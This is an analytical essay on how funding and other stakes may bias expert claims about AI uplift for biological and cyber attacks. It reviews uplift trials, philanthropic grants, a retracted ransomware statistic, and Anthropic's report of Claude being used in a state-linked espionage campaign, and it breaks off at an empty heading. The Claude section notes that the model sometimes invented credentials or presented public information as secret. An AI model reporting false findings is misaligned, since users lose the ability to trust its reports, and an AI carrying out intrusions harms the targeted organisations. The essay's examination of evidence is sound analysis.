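# Incentives, funding and motivated reasoning in expert claims about AI uplift

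## What AI uplift is and how a stake can bend an expert's claim

Uplift is the extra ability to do a harmful task that a person gains from AI, compared with the other means available to them. The term is used mainly in biology and computer security, where governments and AI companies want to know whether a chatbot could help someone carry out an attack that would otherwise be beyond them. Experts disagree. Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND, a US research institute, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that current models raise the danger and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the models of that time posed no immediate risk. The conclusions may differ partly because the later paper covers newer models.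 But people on each side also attribute the other side's view to money, careers or reputation. Assessing those accusations requires knowing what uplift studies measure and how an interest could influence an expert's claim.

### Why a study needs a control group

Someone who completes a task with AI might have completed it with a search engine. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. The researchers took the results as a sign that such models would make dangerous biological agents widely accessible. No group attempted the task with only the internet, so the exercise could not show how much AI added to what the students would have found without it.

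In an uplift study, the missing comparison comes from a control group, the participants who work without AI, usually with only the internet. Researchers assign AI access at random because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or skilled to begin with, and that difference would also affect the results.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a harmless case. In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial on experienced software developers. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks without AI served as the control, rather than a separate group of people. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, according to METR's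 *June August 2025 progress report*. At that rate, a 100-minute job would take 119 minutes. The developers believed that AI was making them faster, so a study that relied on their impressions would have wrongly found a speedup. The figure describes the tools of early 2025 and may not apply to newer ones.

The same logic applies in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they attempted procedures relevant to biological misuse. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The first figure could make an alarming headline if reported without the second. Uplift was −1.4 percentage points as a difference and 0.79 as a ratio. The ratio is very uncertain because so few people succeeded.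 Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and heard of controls ranging from basic internet search to help from human experts. It is also getting harder to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. When METR (2026) repeated its developer experiment with newer tools, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small, and calls the new data unreliable.

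Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a RAND paper applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also distinguishes knowledge from "real uplift" at the bench, where tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing) matters. Two experts can therefore contradict each other about uplift while both report their evidence accurately. Many safety tests provide no evidence about uplift because, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), they rarely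 measure what models add for a would-be attacker beyond conventional tools.

### The experts and who pays them

Biosecurity analysts study how to prevent and contain outbreaks, including deliberate ones. Many work at nonprofits and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been a large private funder of their work. Its grant pages list $4 million over three years in general support for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and a separate $18,550 for a dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests. Governments also fund research. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which gave computer security challenges to 157 people, half of whom worked without AI.

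Virologists mostly depend on research grants, which increasingly come with safety conditions. *Biological research funders prioritize stronger biosecurity and biosafety practices*, from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a meeting where funders explained how they build biosafety and biosecurity reviews into their decisions. A virologist therefore has a stake in being allowed to do the experiment as well as in getting the grant.

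Security practitioners defend computer networks or break into them with permission, and their money comes from employers or from customers who buy protection. Company staff draw a salary from an AI developer and often hold its shares. The categories overlap. Of the 13 people who wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, four worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which both sell models, and the rest worked at universities and a research institute.

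Outside evaluators, who test models they did not build, have the most complicated position. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such testing typically happens when a developer invites or pays for it, and that developers largely control what evaluators assess and what the public sees. Some evaluators are businesses, such as the contractor Signature Science (2026), which advertises its work on testing the laboratory uplift of AI models. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave that access as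 one reason. She listed gifts from AI lab employees as another, but her post predates the present donation rule.

### What can count as a stake

A conflict of interest is a stake, such as money, status or freedom to do research, that could sway a person's professional judgement, whether or not it does. Saying that an expert has one doesn't show that they are wrong.

The stakes in the uplift debate differ in ways that matter for testing the accusations. A grant has an end date, and its renewal may depend on the problem still looking important. Sales depend on what customers fear or want this year. A company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole business, depends on what they expect its models to do later. A developer can also gain from regulation of its rivals, if the rules cost a large company little and a small one a great deal. Shaping rules to that end is usually called regulatory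 capture. Status is a stake that builds up over years. An expert who has warned or scoffed for ten years would lose standing by turning out wrong, and no funder can remove that stake. Freedom to do research is also a stake, and a scientist may defend it without any financial gain.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is only a partial remedy. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than 10,000 papers from three large AI conferences and found explicit conflict-of-interest statements in only three papers, although roughly 15 to 20 percent of the purely academic papers acknowledged industry in some way. They also cite research in which disclosure sometimes made audiences more trusting and could leave advisers feeling free to exaggerate.

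### Five routes from a stake to a claim

An expert's funding could line up with their claim for at least five reasons, and each predicts a different outcome if the funding changes.

Deliberate exaggeration is the crudest way a stake can bend a claim. The expert knows that the evidence is weaker than they say, or stronger if they are deliberately playing uplift down. If an expert is doing this, their public claim should change soon after the money does, while their private estimate stays the same. Their internal documents and confidential advice should also differ from what they tell the press.

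Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Hagendorff and Meding point to medical studies in which physicians denied that financial incentives biased them but were biased anyway. A sincere denial therefore tells us little, and the person's private and public statements should match. If the funder changes, the person's opinion should change slowly or not at all, because they have built up years of arguments for it. Motivated reasoning needs ambiguous evidence, and uplift studies provide it. In Hong and colleagues, a reader who wants reassurance can cite 5.2 percent against 6.6, while one who wants cause for alarm can cite a later analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI (interval 0.74 to 2.62). If motivated reasoning causes much of the disagreement between experts, bigger and cleaner trials should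 narrow it, whoever pays for them.

Experts' claims may also reflect a selection effect, in which nobody's view changes but people who already hold a view are more likely to enter a field or win its grants. Someone who worries about engineered pandemics is more likely to go into biosecurity than someone who thinks the fear is overblown. If the funding ended, these people should keep their beliefs, but over some years fewer of them would have a job that lets them express those beliefs. The key evidence for whether their views changed is what they thought before their first grant. The field is small enough for selection to matter. Paskov and colleagues found their experts partly by asking interviewees for further names, and in later rounds kept hearing names already on the list. Of the 53 people they approached, 16 took part, and only one of the 16 was from an AI company.

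A funder's choice of questions can tilt a literature even when every study in it is honest. Coefficient Giving's call for biosecurity proposals, which closed in May 2026, stated the premise that AI could lower barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons. Applicants may conclude otherwise, but the money still goes to that question. Peppin and colleagues would rather have researchers study the whole chain from intention to release, including access to materials and laboratories, which tends to reveal the remaining obstacles. The choice of questions can also produce false comfort. One practitioner in Paskov's interviews observed that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways that nobody studied. If the studies are honest, a new funder should change the topics but not the answer to any given question, even if its interests are opposite to the previous funder's.

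Filtering happens after the work is done, when someone decides what to publish or quote. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public, four were under review and three were unlikely ever to appear, for proprietary or security reasons. Security can be a good reason to withhold a result, since some results are information hazards (true information whose publication could help someone do harm), but outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld for that reason or because it was inconvenient. Filtering can also happen without anyone ordering it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), assessors who need a developer's cooperation to see its next model may feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that would put that cooperation at risk. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that dependence on industry resources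 can compromise findings without explicit censorship. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on the outcome. Changing the funder alone may do little to reduce filtering, but if someone else gains the right to decide what is published, unseen results should surface and the average published finding should change, even with the same researchers using the same methods.

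These routes can operate at the same time, and a test may detect one but miss the others. If an analyst makes the same claim after a grant ends, that is decent evidence against deliberate exaggeration. It doesn't count against motivated reasoning or selection, because we would expect the same consistency from either.

### One stake, two directions

An AI developer's interest pushes its claims in more than one direction. The company gains by looking powerful, because customers and investors pay for capability, even when it is frightening. It also gains by looking safe, because danger can bring regulation and delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that press backlash over safety incidents gives developers a reason to obscure them. A single announcement can serve both interests by reporting that a model is strong enough to need safeguards and that the safeguards work.

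Evaluators have similar incentives. A lenient report protects their access, while an alarming one increases demand for testing. A biosecurity analyst may attract grants with a warning and lose standing if it proves false. An accuser could therefore say that experts profit from almost any statement they make, unless the accusation specifies the audience and the moment. A developer raising money from investors has different reasons to speak than the same developer addressing a legislature that is about to vote.

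In practice each of the main accusations picks one direction. AI developers turn up on both sides.

| Charge | Who is accused | Alleged stake | Alleged bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money inflates the biological risk | Biosecurity analysts and the nonprofits that employ them | Grants, status | Risk overstated |
| Fear sells | Security vendors and AI developers | Sales, valuation, regulation of rivals | Risk overstated |
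| Companies with models to sell play the risk down | AI developers, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify | Sales, lighter regulation | Risk understated |
| Experts protect their own field | Virologists, other life scientists and security practitioners | Freedom to do research, status | Risk understated |

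## The charge that philanthropic money inflates the biological risk

The oldest version of this charge predates chatbots. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, asked in the title of a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article whether "splashy philanthropy" would make the biosecurity field focus on the wrong risks. She meant Open Philanthropy. Later critics applied her complaint to AI and added specific allegations about studies and employers. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

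### A small field with one large funder

Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, reckless research and deliberate attacks. Lentzos argued that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing much of the field's experienced research talent towards events that could cause a global catastrophe, even though these are among the least likely. She warned that such heavy investment might change the field's thinking irreversibly, and that the foundation had gained influence faster than academics could study its effects. Accountability was also a problem, because a foundation, unlike a government, does not answer even nominally to citizens.

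Lentzos's low estimate of the risk predates her complaint about this funder. In 2014 she argued that even experts struggle to enhance pathogens and that terrorists have little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction. Her *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017) responded to a warning about bioterrorism that Gates gave at a security summit in Munich. It described such concern as a fashion that returns in bursts, as it did after the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone who thought an attack more likely could accept everything she wrote about the concentration of money and welcome that concentration.

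A risk can be the "least likely" without being the "wrong risk" to fund. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory accident has a 50 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 100 people, while an engineered pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance and would kill 10 million. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year from the accident and 10,000 from the pandemic. A funder who goes by expected deaths would prioritize the pandemic, although it is 500 times less likely. To establish that the money is going to the wrong place, Lentzos would have to show that the pandemic's probability is far lower still, or too uncertain for the calculation to be useful.

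The funder itself documented part of what she described. EA Global's *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update* (2018) is a talk from a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize preventing catastrophes. The speaker said Open Philanthropy was paying for graduate study and internships to help people enter biosecurity who were "relatively value aligned with our view" and particularly interested in global catastrophic biological risks. The foundation was deliberately creating a selection effect. This is normal, since a cancer charity also backs people who care about cancer, but the effect is stronger when one foundation supplies much of a small field's private money.

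Established institutions received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) records a grant of $20,192,755 over three years to the centre, which studies epidemics and other health emergencies. The money was for work on biosecurity and global catastrophic risks from pathogens, among other things, and the centre planned to spend some of it on communications and advocacy. NTI received grants in October 2017 and July 2018, then another for work against global catastrophic biological risks. The grant records don't show what the recipients would have studied without the money, and on that point Lentzos was offering an experienced observer's judgement.

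### The footnotes of one policy paper

The charge expanded to include AI in autumn 2023, when governments were considering whether to restrict open-weight models. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, examined the evidence that such models would help bioterrorists. LessWrong is a forum popular with people who worry about AI. As a sample, 1a3orn took *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and looked up every source it cited on biological risk.

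The essay begins with two tests. Under the substitution test, a model must provide information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the blocker test, the lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn compares this to the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, not learning the physics. If missing knowledge accounts for 0.1 percent of the difficulty, a model that teaches it perfectly removes only that 0.1 percent. A control group helps with the substitution test, but an experiment in which people only write plans cannot settle the blocker test, even with a control group.

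Some of the citations led to background papers on chemistry software built around GPT-4. In one, experts had designed 17 tools for GPT-4, so the model's own contribution is hard to isolate. Other citations led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor more than internet access alone. 1a3orn counted this as "more than zero evidence" but objected that Anthropic had published only its conclusion. Readers could not tell how large the effect was, or whether the experts had spent comparable time with a search engine.

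That left two papers that 1a3orn considered attempts at science, or at least at serious thought. One was the 2023 exercise with students and chatbots, which had no control group. The other, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, contained no experiment, cited the student exercise to support one of its points, and described the risks as "still largely speculative". While 1a3orn was writing, people from the group behind the student exercise released another experiment, again without a control group. Several documents that seemed to confirm one another therefore relied on the student exercise alone. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, 1a3orn found nothing in the chain that could have shown that open-weight models were fine.

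1a3orn then listed what Open Philanthropy had given to the people and organisations involved.

| Recipient | Connection to the citations | Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Employer of two authors of the student exercise | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Think tank behind a statement on AI and biosecurity | About $0.5 million |
| Author of *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* | Wrote the overview without experiments | $77,000 |
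| Center for AI Safety | Cited the student exercise in a paper on catastrophic AI risks | At least $4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |

The total is about $11 million, though most of it is funding for whole organisations and not for these particular papers.

1a3orn offered two explanations. In the innocent one, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open-weight models were dangerous, the researchers it funded ran experiments that could not answer the question, and policy writers then overstated the results. In the other, the foundation "got what they paid for", which was research good enough for a footnote in papers by people who already wanted a ban. 1a3orn said the real explanation might fall between the two, but doubted that the research was aimed at finding the truth.

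Anyone can check that the papers lack control groups and that the grants were made. 1a3orn infers the purpose, but cites no grant condition, internal message or witness to support the inference. 1a3orn also doesn't consider that researchers who were already convinced of the danger may have regarded a control group as a formality. That would be motivated reasoning or selection, and it would produce the same weak papers without anyone having ordered them.

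### What the grantees and their colleagues answered

A coauthor of the newer SecureBio experiment replied under *Propaganda or Science* and conceded the main point about method, saying the team had discussed a search-engine comparison beforehand and decided against it. The coauthor agreed that the paper did not show that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future models would, because they would serve as cheap expert tutors. The coauthor asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn answered that most of the laboratory questions a tutor would handle are innocent and that closed models answer them too, so the argument gave no particular reason to restrict open-weight models.

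Other commenters thought that 1a3orn had attacked a claim nobody was making. The policy paper says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to that distinction, but noted that the same paper called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and recommended action soon. If the worry was always about future models, then something other than weak experiments on 2023 models had persuaded people, and it is fair to ask why the footnotes cited those experiments.

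An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy wrote that in a year and a half they could recall the foundation asking for specific work only once, for a project of case studies on standards. The employee could not remember colleagues choosing a topic to please the funder. This is one person's experience at one organisation, and it is also consistent with a selection effect, because a foundation that chooses people who share its concerns has little need to instruct them.

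James Smith raised a fact that is harder to reconcile with 1a3orn's darker explanation. Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that controlling access to it would not help much. Another commenter pointed out that the foundation had supported the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which housed a researcher whose paper 1a3orn had cited approvingly for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle. The two commenters may have meant the same paper, but even one counterexample refutes the idea that the foundation's money always leads to the same conclusion.

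It leaves room for a subtler problem, however, which is that authors filter the evidence when they choose what to cite. 1a3orn could find no mention of the Future of Humanity Institute's paper on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website, while policy documents repeatedly cited the student exercise. Funders had supported work that reached each conclusion, but later authors passed on only one of them.

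A SecureBio employee, who disclosed the Open Philanthropy funding, gave a different reason for the thin public evidence, saying that people in the field are confident partly because of information hazards that outsiders never see. The employee acknowledged that this position is weak, because nobody can correct someone who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws on the strength of secret information should be above reproach in its reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted opponents to work through the evidence with it. The employee answered that laws about nuclear secrets and spying already depend on private information. Another commenter brought up Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

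Secrecy can explain why an expert believes more than the published papers support, but it is a poor excuse for a missing control group. A paper could report how far people got with only the internet without revealing what they found, and the SecureBio team had already left most of the sensitive details out of its paper.

Some of the essay's admirers blamed the community rather than the funder. One commenter thought that people in AI safety had accepted headline results because biology was outside their expertise, and admitted doing the same. Information hazards made this worse because there was less to check. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws a related contrast between AI risk researchers, who look for ways AI could help someone build a weapon, and biosecurity practitioners, who look at the most critical limiting factors. It adds that an attacker has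 cheaper and more predictable weapons for almost any practical aim.

If the community explanation is right, unfunded members of the same circles should repeat the same weak citations as funded ones, but nobody in the exchange checked whether they do. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because Open Philanthropy had spent years helping to build that community, and had said so in 2018. Some of the pressure to take the question of funding seriously came from inside the movement. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* (2023), a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant was unsure that the accusation of low-quality or disingenuous science was right but thought it improper to say nothing about it.

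### What researchers told Politico

Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (December 2023) described a network of effective altruists in Washington and quoted a named source for the charge. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University who had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors there had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other topics, explicitly to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy.

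A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant, in 2016. The spokesperson said that the centre did not direct its work towards existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to do so. The centre had recently held one meeting on AI and biotechnology, which the foundation had not paid for.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Connell spoke of catastrophic risks and the spokesperson denied working on existential ones, but a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people without threatening humanity's survival. The 2019 grant has "Global Catastrophic Risks" in its title, which supports the link between the money and the topic. The centre's earlier interest in the topic is a good reason to think that the foundation chose a like-minded institution. Connell is the only source for the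 allegation that managers pushed the topic to win grants. If the centre had held only one meeting on AI, we can learn little from her account about AI uplift in particular. Her complaint is closer to Lentzos's than to 1a3orn's.

Connell's present university, Rutgers, has also received $400,000 from Open Philanthropy for discussions of life sciences governance, according to the foundation's list of grants in the field, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. The grant shows how hard it is to find a biosecurity researcher with no institutional tie to the foundation, though it doesn't mean that Connell's own work drew on the money.

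Other researchers would speak only anonymously. One, who feared losing funding, complained that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. Two more said that groups linked to effective altruism funded their organisations and might retaliate. Both had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise biosecurity risks. If such fears are common, funded sceptics keep quiet and outsiders overestimate how far the experts agree. This could happen even if no funder punished anybody. But Politico documented only the fear, among a few anonymous researchers, and gave no example of a researcher who had lost a grant for dissenting.

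The reporting on RAND has firmer facts but a less well-supported conclusion. RAND received more than $15 million in AI and biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and the same year it played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Staff funded by the foundation also worked in all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to look into AI. These facts show access to policymakers, but not that RAND would have advised differently without the grants. In a comment under the earlier essay, 1a3orn had added that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and thought this should count for something. Yet the RAND study discussed there compared teams using AI with teams that had only the internet, so at least one recipient was running an experiment that could have undercut the worries about biological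 risk.

Some of the critics Politico interviewed thought the effective altruists were sincere. Connell called them "people who firmly believe that they're doing good", and Representative Ted Lieu, who doubted the threat, thought they believed what they said. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said that plenty of people in technology disagree but lack the funding or institutions to argue the other side. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, credited it with starting to build a policy network nearly ten years earlier, when nobody was paying attention to AI risk. If that is right, the belief came before the political opportunity, which is evidence against deliberate exaggeration but not evidence that the belief is correct. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reported a similar mixture of deep concern about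 the billionaires' influence and acceptance that longer-term AI risks belong in the policy debate.

Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico that focusing on catastrophes did not mean dismissing all other research. He said people had derided the foundation's pandemic work as speculative until COVID made everyone wish there had been more of it. He argued that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be limited, and that a broad set of experts now recognised the risks from AI. He added that there was "genuine and important expert disagreement", which the foundation did not want to hide.

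COVID is good evidence against the claim that pandemic preparedness was a waste of talent, but it is much weaker evidence that chatbots help attackers, because nothing about COVID depended on a chatbot. 1a3orn's objection also applies to the appeal to a broad set of experts. When a funder supports many of the people who agree with it, their number gives an outsider weaker evidence than it seems to. It would be more useful to count the experts who reached the same view with no connection to the money.

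### The complaint and the grants since 2023

More recent evidence comes from outside the papers that 1a3orn dissected. *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts the December 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, which found no immediate risk, with OpenAI's April 2025 assessment that its models were approaching the ability to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. OpenAI has its own interests, but it does not depend on Open Philanthropy's grants. Attributing the concern to philanthropic money now requires explaining why a company that sells the models came to share it.

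Lentzos's complaint about misplaced attention has held up better. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni discusses an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson of a British think tank. Hersman and Nelson welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics, but object that the field concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, organised terrorist groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Their version of the complaint includes no accusation about funding. Researchers may also have practical reasons to study novices, since undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects.

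The foundation has become more explicit about existential risk. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals says that advances in AI and biotechnology may increase it, whereas the Johns Hopkins spokesperson had distanced the centre from that category in 2023. The first stage was an expression of interest of at most 500 words, so people without an existing relationship with the funder could apply, but those who doubt the call's premise about risk still have less reason to do so.

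Open Philanthropy's grants now reach people ranging from students to legislators. The largest recent example on record is $4.6 million over two years to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which works on US biodefence policy (Open Philanthropy, *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support*, 2024). Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop* describes a $198,000 grant for a workshop that congressional staff attended. The same page lists $264,000 for the MIT research group of Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the student exercise, and the $4 million grant to SecureBio, nearly three times the total 1a3orn had counted for that organisation in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation has since backed SecureBio too. Open Philanthropy also lists smaller grants of $141,222 for a biosecurity fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, $86,981 for health security scholars at Johns Hopkins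 and $7,500 for a networking event run by Effective Altruism UK.

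## The charge that security vendors and AI developers sell fear

Companies that sell security products or powerful AI models can make money from warnings that alarm people, whereas foundations do not. Critics accuse security vendors of exaggerating what criminals do with AI, and AI developers of exaggerating what their own models can do. The best-documented example comes from the vendors.

### The 80.83 percent

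Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) linked 80.83 percent of 2,811 ransomware incidents to criminals who use AI. Two of its four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school. The other two were a co-founder and a threat researcher at Safe Security, which sells software that scores a company's cyber risk.

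The authors classified whole criminal groups as AI-enabled, rather than individual incidents, so every attack by those groups counted towards the total, whether or not it involved AI. They did not explain how they decided which groups used AI. For Akira, a group with 314 incidents in 2024, they cited a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

The total of 2,811 is also misleading. According to the paper's tables, it is the number of attacks in 2024 by just ten gangs, all of which the paper lists as "AI-associated". Eight of them carried out the 2,272 attacks in the numerator, and the other two, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539. The headline figure is therefore the eight gangs' share of the attacks by all ten. It leaves out every other gang, so it could not have shown how much ransomware involves AI even if all the labels had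 been right.

The claim also became stronger as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributes the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the executive summary describes AI as driving 80 percent of attacks. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary* records the group's founder, Stuart Madnick, repeating the stronger version to an audience. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told readers of a security trade site that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive real-world data.

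Two well-known security researchers then criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called it "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said it wrongly claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI. Marcus Hutchins objected that the paper seemed to count any use of AI in any capacity and never explained how that use was detected. He had tracked many of the gangs as part of his job and said they did not use AI.

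Hutchins added that several groups in the paper had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. The paper does name old groups, including Maze and REvil, but only as examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do, and they are not among the ten gangs whose attacks it counts. The objection therefore damages the authors' credibility more than it changes their percentage.

MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and posted a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. The school also removed references to the paper from *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article by Church on its own site. Michael Siegel, the lead author, told critics that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. That position is reasonable, but the call to find a way to measure AI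 use is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had reported a measurement to two decimal places.

### What the authors stood to gain

The paper's cover showed that two of its authors worked for Safe Security, but the paper didn't disclose Siegel's own tie to the company. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* web page lists him as a member. The page is undated and doesn't mention payment, so it confirms the tie but doesn't establish that he held the seat in April 2025 or earned anything from it. It also describes the company as "uniquely positioned to become a unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion.

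The relationship was useful to both sides. Elsewhere on its site, Safe Security advertises its scoring model as "joint research at MIT". In May 2025 its co-founder was due to speak on a panel that Siegel moderated, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI & Cybersecurity Conference 2025 Materials Packet* (2025). As a defence, the paper recommends automated, AI-driven risk quantification, which Safe Security sells, and it cites an article on the company's website for the recommendation.

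This is stronger evidence than anything in the dispute over philanthropic money, because both the stake and the error are documented. It doesn't establish whether anyone meant to deceive, but people trying to mislead would probably not publish the tables that let readers redo the sum. Motivated reasoning is a more likely explanation, because people checking a number can be expected to miss even an easily found error if none of them wants the number to be smaller.

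The people who caught the error also earn their living in security, so working in the industry doesn't by itself make someone endorse alarming claims. Hutchins thought the paper was part of a growing trend of technology companies disguising marketing as academic research. One bad paper can't establish a trend, and its error doesn't show that criminals rarely use AI.

### The espionage report

The charge against AI developers centres on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2025 the company announced that it had disrupted a spying operation by a group it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) put the AI's share of the work at 80 to 90 percent, with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. The attackers tried to break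 into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

Uplift depends on what the same attackers could have done with the automated tools that hackers already use, so the share of the work done by AI does not measure it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised this point in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have handled.

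Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, came closest to offering a comparison when he told CyberScoop he thought the operation would otherwise have taken about ten people. He also said that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, which humans did, and that a person reviewed Claude's results before it moved on to the next stage. His account is compatible with the 80 to 90 percent figure, because someone can do a tenth of the work by volume and still be indispensable. But it implies a larger human role than the company's phrase "without substantial human intervention" does.

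Some of the exaggeration came from outside Anthropic. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, when the company had claimed about 30 attempts. Anthropic itself first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also volunteered in the announcement that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, an admission that would be unusual in an advertisement.

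Security practitioners complained mostly about what Anthropic's report left out. It gave no indicators of compromise, which reports of this kind usually contain. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. One consultant quoted by the technology news site The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont said it contained nothing that defenders could act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described.

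Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company, and did not want to release them publicly. That would help the recipients, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word. The Stack pointed out that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on a different group that it believed was using AI. The cases are similar, although Anthropic may have had reasons for caution that Volexity did not.

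### The accusation of regulatory capture

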